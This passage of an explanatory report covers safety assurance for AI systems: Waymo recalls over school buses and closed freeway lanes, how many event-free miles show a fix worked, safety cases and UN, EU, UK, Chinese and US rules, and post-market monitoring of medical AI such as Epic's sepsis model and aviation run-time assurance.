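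On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of these incidents is confidential.

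Without the total and the dates, we can't tell from "most" whether the fix helped. If there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by 76%. Even so, 30 incidents would mean the repair was incomplete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

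### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and on 17 June filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles.

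These incidents look alike, but a fix for some of them may not prevent the others. A better list of planned closures helps a car that misses a sign, but it may do nothing for a car that detects the cones and steers between them to avoid something else. The June software therefore improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

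The problem returned in the autumn. Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came three days after an update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

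On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also objected to a car that had tried to get past a highway patrol cruiser holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country, and on 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Some coverage gave the number as 3,871, the figure in the June filing.

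According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents but was still working on a permanent fix. On the same day, Waymo filed a separate recall about officers directing traffic, after a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

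### Limiting where the cars drive

Keeping the cars off freeways narrows their operational design domain. This is a good temporary remedy because it takes effect at once and engineers don't need to know the cause. Waymo did something similar for flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars could slow down but fail to stop for a flooded, possibly impassable lane on faster roads. A letter from NHTSA confirms that by 20 April 2026 Waymo had tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps while it developed a full repair.

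A limit based on the weather is safer than a rule against driving in flooded lanes, because the rule works only if the cars respond correctly to flooding. Limits also have side effects. For example, a car that avoids the freeway passes more pedestrians and cyclists.

### How many event-free miles show that a repair worked

US manufacturers report how many recalled vehicles they have repaired. Rivian, for example, had updated 24,150 of the 24,214 cars (99.7%) it recalled because their driver assistance software could misidentify other vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026). This figure shows how many cars received the update, but not whether the update worked.

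To test the repair itself, engineers can use the 3/*n* rule again. If the old rate was *r* incidents per mile, 3/*r* miles without an incident show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. Showing that it has fallen by at least 90% takes 30/*r*. The table gives the miles needed if the old rate was one incident per 500,000 miles:

| Incidents since the repair | To show any improvement | To show that the rate has at least halved | To show a fall of at least 90% |
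|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million | 3.0 million | 15 million |
| 1 | 2.4 million | 4.7 million | 24 million |
| 2 | 3.1 million | 6.3 million | 31 million |

Outsiders don't have Waymo's freeway mileage, so they can only measure incidents per day. There were eight in the 37 days up to 6 November, or one every 4.6 days. At that rate, it would take 14 days without an incident to show any improvement and about 139 to show a 90% fall, assuming the cars drove as much on freeways as before. The old rate is also uncertain, because a count of eight is consistent with a true average of about 3.5 to 16 incidents per 37 days. If the average was 3.5, it would take 32 days without an incident to show any improvement.

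The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, but these were not. All seven Bay Area incidents in May happened on the same day, possibly because several cars encountered the same closure. A month without incidents may mean only that no car encountered the kind of closure that causes them, so engineers should count closures as well as miles. To support the earlier example's limit of one entry per 100,000 closures, a fleet would have to pass about 300,000 closures without entering one. At 200,000 closures a year, that would take 18 months.

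Cars that stay off freeways don't collect this evidence, so an operator must first recreate the recorded incidents in simulation and on a track. A few cars with safety drivers can then return to freeways where the operator knows about the closures, before the rest of the fleet does.

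## Writing the safety case and meeting vehicle guidelines

Before an operator returns its cars to the freeway, it has to explain why its simulations, track tests and event-free miles are enough. A safety case is that explanation, written as a structured argument backed by evidence. It is the central requirement in the UN rules of June 2026.

### A safety case for closed lanes

A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. The evidence consists of test results and other records, and the argument explains why they support the claim. "Our cars handle roadworks safely" is too vague. For the robotaxi in the earlier examples, a better claim would be:

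*On mapped city streets, at up to 50 km/h and in rain of up to 7 mm per hour, the car enters a closed lane at no more than 1 in 100,000 closures.*

The argument uses the earlier limits for perception (1 miss in 1,000 closures) and the monitor (1 miss in 100 of those cases), which multiply to 1 in 100,000. It needs several supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
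| Perception reports the closure at least 50 metres ahead, with no more than 1 miss in 1,000 | 3,000 different closures without a miss | Nearly all the closures used the same kind of cone |
| The monitor catches at least 99% of the closures that perception misses | 300 staged misses, all caught | Heavy spray blinds the sensors that both depend on |
| The planner stays out of any lane that perception reports as closed | Simulated closures with other hazards nearby | A car steers between cones to avoid something else |
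| The car can stop within 35 metres of an alarm | Braking tests on wet roads | Worn tyres lengthen the stopping distance |
| The evidence applies to the software now in the cars | Regression tests on each new version | An update changes the car's behaviour in a way the tests don't cover |

Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. One defeater in this case is that the 300 misses have to be staged. At the permitted miss rate, a fleet would have to pass about 300,000 closures to collect that many real ones. Engineers can stage a miss by, for example, deleting the closure from the perception software's output, but the camera image is still clear, so the miss is easier for the monitor to detect than a real one caused by spray.

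Together, the first two tests support the main claim with only 90% confidence, because each has up to a 5% chance of passing a system that exceeds its limit. To reach 95%, the developer would need about 3,700 closures and 370 misses.

The most serious problem is that the multiplication leaves out the planner. Suppose the planner sends the car into a lane already detected as closed at 1 in 10,000 closures, and the monitor doesn't catch these errors. The car would then enter about 11 closed lanes per 100,000 closures instead of 1. Such planner errors could well happen, since Waymo named giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards as a possible cause of its closed-lane incidents in May 2026.

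The developer should also decide in advance which results on the road would make it reconsider the safety case. If the claim is true, a fleet that passes 50,000 closures in three months should average 0.5 entries into closed lanes, and chance alone would produce three or more entries in only about 1.4% of such periods. It would therefore be reasonable to withdraw the claim and keep the cars away from roadworks after three entries in one period.

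### Standards and methods

Several standards and published methods help developers build safety cases. A contract or a regulator can require a developer to follow a particular standard or method, although none is law by itself.

| Document | Subject | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | That safety measures match the rating of each hazard |
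| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiencies | That the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | That the AI component meets its safety requirements and that its data are suitable |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Whole automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4 | That design, testing and operation together make the system safe |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Products that operate without human supervision | That the safety case is complete and well supported |
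| AMLAS (University of York, 2021) | Machine-learning components | That requirements, data, training and testing support the component's safety |
| SACE (University of York, 2022) | Whole autonomous systems in their surroundings | That the system is safe in its intended conditions and when it leaves them |

In the closed-lane example, ISO 26262 covers a failed camera, and ISO 21448 covers fallen cones that a working camera misreads. ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS help with the cone detector's data and training. The other three apply to the whole car, including how it responds when it can't find an open lane.

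UL 4600 lists many topics that a developer's safety case should address and requires independent assessment. But it doesn't set an acceptable crash rate, so two developers could both follow it while accepting very different risks.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, wants regulators to accept compliance with such standards wherever they overlap with the UN rules. This would avoid some duplicate paperwork. But regulators should check how far the overlap goes, because a company can follow ISO 26262 carefully and still have little evidence that its perception software detects pedestrians.

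### What the UN rules require

The UN rules cover systems at Level 3 and above. They separate features that need a person ready to take over from those that don't, as the car-security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation commented on the January 2026 draft almost paragraph by paragraph, and UN experts made further changes before the vote in June.

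Every manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the people and procedures it uses to control risk throughout the vehicle's life. Authorities audit this system. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, they would check that the company's safety policy covers its objectives, the risks of its work, who is responsible for what, and how it involves staff in a culture of safety. Uber's test programme would probably have failed such an audit in 2018, when it had no safety division and rarely checked the videos of its operators.

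However, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft doesn't specify how often audits take place, what qualifications auditors need, or whether one country has to accept another's audit. A company can also have good written procedures and ignore them, so auditors should pick a few real incidents and trace what the company did about each.

Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and show that each test environment is credible. For simulation, the draft calls for records of the qualifications of staff who work on the tools. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that regulators should instead look at how reliable the results are. The objection has merit, because comparing the simulator with a track gives much better evidence than staff qualifications do. Authorities may, but need not, run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's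 results.

Overall, the car has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, manufacturers can apply this standard by comparing the car with a model driver, as Waymo does, or by defining how a competent and careful driver behaves and checking that the car does the same. They can also combine approaches.

Some of the draft's more specific requirements are absolute. For example, the car's driving "shall not cause collisions", and the car must comply with traffic rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that no driving system can guarantee it will never cause a collision, because something may block its sensors or another road user may act unpredictably. The Alliance would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. The draft also requires a car to stay still after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it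 to move. That would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash, but a car could wait a long time where emergency services are slow to arrive.

The safety case must describe the system, explain the safety concept, and connect claims to evidence. Someone independent must review it, though the draft doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

Vehicles must store data about automated driving. Under the draft guidance, investigators could retrieve these data through an interface that follows a public standard, and the car's display would show when the system was switched on or off. After a crash like the one in Katy, investigators would also need pedal data.

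After release, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. It wants US regulators to go further and require manufacturers to report the miles driven with the system on, and whether the car was outside its design domain or using remote assistance.

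The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would prefer narrower reporting. It argues that the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a minor collision can damage a sensor badly enough for the car to need towing. Such reports would add clutter, but authorities can filter them out more easily than they can find events that nobody reported.

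The reporting rules also have a gap that the UN group should close. Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a minimal risk condition, which the UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition". But SAE International noted in an April 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that the text does not require a report when a car reaches that condition in an unsafe place. On this reading, the Baidu robotaxis that stopped in the middle lane of Wuhan's ring roads would not have been reportable under that item.

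Regulators are also looking for ways to detect problems before a crash. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research that used following distance and time to collision to distinguish crashes from normal driving. In data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, following distance had an AUROC of 88% and time to collision had one of 83%, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The data came from human drivers, and automated cars may get into dangerous situations in other ways.

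### One set of requirements, two legal instruments

The UN forum put essentially the same technical requirements into two instruments with very different legal effects.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that these regulations are binding once a country applies them, and that participating countries recognise each other's approvals. A manufacturer therefore needs approval before selling a vehicle, but doesn't need a separate one for each participating country.

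Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News had reported in June that the new rules would probably take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's members of the regulation on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object.

The regulation would enter into force on the day of its adoption, so the earliest date is around 30 January 2027. It won't bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date.

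Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties also include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template for national rules and doesn't bind manufacturers directly. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU and the UK, established it by consensus vote on 24 June 2026, and three others abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that member countries are expected to start the process of putting all or part of the template into national law. A country that finds it can't must explain why in writing. The American vote in favour therefore created no new duties for companies in the United States.

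### How national rules compare

| Place | Main rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles | In force, and manufacturers need approval before sale |
| UK | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but the government is still working out the details |
| China | National standard GB 44721:2026 for Levels 3 and 4 | Published, and mandatory for new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 |
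| US, federal | General vehicle safety law | No safety standard specific to automated driving |
| California | State permits | In force, for both testing and public service |

The EU already requires much of what is in the UN rules, including a safety management system, checks on simulation tools and reports from vehicles in use, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon after adoption. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, criticised a draft of the EU rules for letting authorities check by audit alone whether a car follows another country's traffic rules. It wants authorities to test the car on that country's roads as well. This is sensible, because a document can list a foreign road sign that the car's perception software has not been trained to recognise.

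In the UK, a vehicle will need both technical approval and authorisation to drive itself. Before authorising it, the government has to be satisfied that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the principles for making that decision, proposes the careful and competent driver as the standard. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

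The department chose not to set a higher standard partly because nobody has defined or measured one. But the same is largely true of "careful and competent", which people in the department's workshops found somewhat ambiguous. The Act requires the government to assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year, which should show whether the standard works in practice.

TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, a UK proposal, would also have the operator write a deployment safety case that sets out its monitoring duties. This would be useful because a safe car can still be part of an unsafe service. For example, a manufacturer's safety case for the vehicle might not have covered the shortage of remote assistants during San Francisco's power cut.

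China's mandatory standard will apply to all vehicle types from 1 July 2028, a year after it applies to new ones. A Chinese representative told the UN working party that the standard builds on the draft UN template and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs). For instance, if the person in a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes as it brings itself to a stop (GlobalAutoRegs).

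US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes afterwards, through crash reporting, defect investigations and recalls. In July 2026 the agency began updating its guidance on automated driving. The planned topics include safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks, and the public can comment until at least 31 July 2027. The guidance may help careful developers, but careless ones can ignore it because it is voluntary.

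Manufacturers need permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy autonomous vehicles, and the state's utilities commission separately licenses passenger services. The department can also act quickly when something goes wrong, as when it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. Consumer Reports wants any federal rules to preserve such state powers.

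### Are safety cases better than fixed tests?

Fixed tests are easier to enforce, but a developer can tune its software to pass them. If the law required every car to stop at ten staged lane closures, a car could pass all ten and still drive through one marked only with tape. With a safety case, the developer has to explain why its tests are enough for its own cars and streets, and update the argument when either changes. Reviewers can also challenge the developer's assumptions. If the developer assumes remote assistants can answer every request about a dark traffic light, a reviewer can ask what happens when a third of the city loses power.

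The main danger is confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A developer with millions of event-free miles could easily make the same mistake. One remedy is to have a separate team try to disprove the case, and to judge that team by the problems it finds.

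Self-assessment makes the bias worse. Consumer Reports supports safety cases but warns that without independent checks they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants companies to be allowed to use internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, partly to protect trade secrets. Internal review is useful and usually faster, but an employer can overrule its staff. For a driverless service, outsiders should review at least the claims that, if wrong, could lead to someone's death, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

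There is also no pass mark. Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation want very different levels of regulation, but both object that the UN draft doesn't explain how to measure whether a car matches a competent and careful driver. The Alliance adds that manufacturers can't tell how many scenarios or tests are "sufficient". Developers can set their own limits, such as one entry into a closed lane per 100,000 closures, but each has an incentive to choose a limit it can meet. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing limits for a few common hazards and letting developers justify the rest in their safety cases.

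In September 2026 the UK listed requirements without matching assessments, and assessments without matching requirements, in UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

Good reviewers of safety cases are scarce. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that no country has the expertise to assess these cases as deeply as the UN draft proposes. Its members would benefit from lighter review, but the concern is plausible. If a case contained 3,000 pieces of evidence and each took two hours to check, one person working full time would need more than three years to check them all.

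Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample of the evidence. If at least 3% of the evidence is flawed, a sample of 100 pieces has about a 95% chance of including a flawed one. But a random sample would probably miss a single critical error, so reviewers should also check every piece of evidence that a major claim depends on.

Lawsuits could make safety cases less honest. In the United States, people who sue a manufacturer can often obtain its internal documents, and a candid list of defeaters could help them in court. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants legal protection so that safety analyses can't be used as admissions. Some protection may be worthwhile if it leads engineers to write down their doubts, but it shouldn't let a company hide a danger it knew about and ignored.

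End-to-end driving systems will make review even harder. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group consider specific requirements for them, because outsiders have limited insight into how they make decisions, and investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. The Netherlands has proposed audits of how companies manage their AI, partly so that companies don't need a new approval every time they update a model.

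Approving every update separately could overwhelm the reviewers, but reviewing only those that look dangerous could miss some that are. The update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses changed only how they predicted other road users' behaviour, and it might not have looked dangerous. Before each release, developers should identify every claim in the safety case that the change could affect and collect new evidence for it. If the car uses an end-to-end network, a change could affect almost every claim about how it drives.

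## Monitoring AI in medicine and aviation

Waymo could watch how its cars drove and see that they were passing stopped school buses. A hospital may have to wait weeks to learn whether a model's prediction was wrong, and by then treatment prompted by the prediction may have changed the outcome. Aircraft makers need most of their safety evidence before a plane carries passengers, because it can't stop in flight if something goes wrong.

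### Before the diagnosis arrives

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the probability that a spot on a lung CT scan is cancer, and the biopsy result takes six weeks. Until then, the hospital can't count the model's errors, but it can check for input drift, which means that its patients and scans no longer resemble those in the model's test data.

The population stability index is a common measure of input drift:

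PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of patients in group i in the test data, and qᵢ is the share now.

| Age | Share in the test data | Share this month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.20 / 0.30) = 0.041 |
| 50 to 69 | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln(0.45 / 0.50) = 0.005 |
| 70 and over | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(0.35 / 0.20) = 0.084 |

The total is 0.13. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift, so 0.13 is worth checking. But the rule doesn't account for the number of patients. With only 20 patients in a month, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time.

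The index doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate, since it may handle older patients well. Sudden jumps are often more informative because they can reveal a data fault. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that uses Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. In a hospital, an input monitor could catch such a mistake the same day.

Once results arrive, the hospital can check calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match what happens. If 200 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 should have cancer. If 36 do, the model understates the risk, and a gap that large would very rarely occur by chance. The AUROC might not change, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Engineers can often correct this error by rescaling the scores, without retraining the model.

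An average can also hide a problem in one group of patients. If the model detects 90% of cancers in most patients but only 60% in a group that accounts for a tenth of all cancers, its overall detection rate is still 87%. A hospital that sees 20 cancers a month would need 15 months to collect 30 from that group, and even then the margin of error on the group's detection rate would be about 18 percentage points. Pooling data with other hospitals is usually the only practical way to find such a gap quickly.

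When an outcome takes too long to observe, an earlier one can serve as a warning that a model is getting worse. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day 5. This check gives results 25 days sooner, but it could miss a decline in how well the model predicts deaths after day 5.

Early results can mislead too, because doctors tend to biopsy the most suspicious spots first. If 15 of the first 30 biopsies find cancer but only 20 of all 100 patients have it, an early count gives a rate of 50% instead of 20%. The hospital should compare groups of patients after the same length of follow-up. It should also follow up a random sample of patients with low scores, because they may otherwise never get a biopsy that could reveal a missed cancer.

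### When the alert changes the outcome

An alert that leads to successful treatment can make the model seem less accurate, because the deterioration it predicted doesn't happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless someone intervenes. A model raises an alert for 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and the treatment that follows prevents deterioration in 40 of the 80.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | What the hospital records |
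|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate after an alert | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Patients who deteriorate without an alert | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 67% |
| Precision | 40% | 20% |

If treatment had saved all 80 patients, the recorded detection rate would be zero. A hospital that judged the model by that rate alone might switch it off even though it was saving lives.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that estimates how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented. For the example above, it works like this:

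1. Estimate the effect of treatment. Suppose it lowers the risk of deterioration by 25 percentage points on average among the patients who receive it.
2. Compare how many patients received it before and after the model arrived. Suppose the share rose from 10% to 26%.
3. Multiply the increase by the effect: 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, or 40 patients in 1,000.
4. Add these 40 to the patients who deteriorated after an alert. That makes 80 out of a total of 100, so the true detection rate is 80%.

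In the researchers' simulations, when the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected detection rate was off by about 40% and precision by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones.

The first step is the weakest. Doctors treat the sickest patients most often, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients would misestimate the treatment's effect, and nobody can prove that an analysis has accounted for every relevant difference between the two groups. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, while many hospital models update their predictions throughout the stay.

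A more reliable approach is to withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. But once doctors rely on the alerts, withholding them could put those patients at risk. Robotaxi developers have a similar problem when a safety driver takes over, but they can simulate what the car would have done. Simulating what would have happened to an untreated patient is much harder.

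### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 the health-records company Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 63%, below the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but sepsis occurred in only 843 of them (12%), so it caught 33% of the sepsis cases. In 183 of the cases it caught, the patient had not received antibiotics promptly, so an alert might have sped up treatment in about one of every 38 stays with alerts.

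Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that definition by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, which is little help to them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) supports the Michigan result, with a pooled AUROC of 65% across three studies of the model.

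Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | False alarm rate | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Median warning time |
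|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 82% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 85% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 90% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The second version performed better than the first at every site, but the sites differ so much that a hospital can't rely on another's results. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but not the highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis was much rarer there than in Oregon.

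The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, but 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. With these patients included, the model gave a usable warning for only about 42% of the site's cases.

Staff face more false alarms than the table shows, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues counted each score separately and found that staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours led to far fewer alerts, but most of those were still false.

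The alerts may have made the model look better than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels and the sites had already used alerts from the first version. They also checked results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major gaps beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. The study didn't test whether the new model saves lives.

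In August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Waymo can replace the software in its whole fleet within weeks, while a hospital can keep running a model for years after a better one is available.

### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recall events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were involved in 109 of these events, and 79 came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for devices cleared the same way in general.

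Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require testing on new patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the link was much less certain after the researchers accounted for other differences. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so some recalls may have had little to do with AI.

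Recall counts also leave out failures that nobody notices. If a model fails to detect a cancer that doctors find a year later, they may never trace the delay back to the model. A device may therefore have a low recall rate because it is safe or because nobody is checking it.

### Rules for updating and monitoring medical AI

A model that has drifted may need retraining, but a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for such changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without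 a new submission for each one.

For the lung model, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version detects at least 90% of 500 confirmed cancers and does no worse in any listed group of patients. The plan wouldn't cover using the model to diagnose a different disease.

The manufacturer should not keep reusing the same test images. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. A good plan therefore requires fresh test data or limits the number of attempts.

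The FDA's position on monitoring devices in use is less settled. Its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025, and finishing it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In August 2026, the agency also asked for views on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). Manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a wrong prediction may not look like a malfunction.

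In December, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results in dashboards. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the dashboards will not appear soon.

Hospitals can prepare for AI failures themselves. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker wants hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they would notice a failure and who may switch the device off. The second decision is easy to forget, but without it, a night nurse who notices that nearly every patient has an alert may not know whom to call.

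EU law is more specific about what manufacturers must do after release. Under the Medical Device Regulation, they must collect and analyse data on their devices in use and, for all but the lowest-risk class, regularly update a safety report. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which could reveal drift before anyone is badly hurt. When they correct a device already in use, they must issue a field safety notice, though Ren and colleagues found such notices for only 39 of the 903 devices they studied. The EU's AI Act has further monitoring duties for high-risk systems, but these do not apply yet.

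### A verified backup for aircraft

Regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

With run-time assurance, engineers don't have to prove this for the most complex software. As in the Simplex design for cars, a monitor switches to a simpler backup before the complex function can do harm. ASTM International's standard F3269, first published in 2017, describes how to do this in aircraft. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup as strictly as the danger requires, so the aircraft's safety doesn't depend on the complex function working correctly.

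The best evidence that this approach works is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system in US fighter aircraft, which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. The human pilot, who may pass out in a hard turn or lose track of the ground, takes the place of the unverified function. The system constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path is about to touch the safety margin above the ground, the system takes control, pulls up and hands control back to the pilot.

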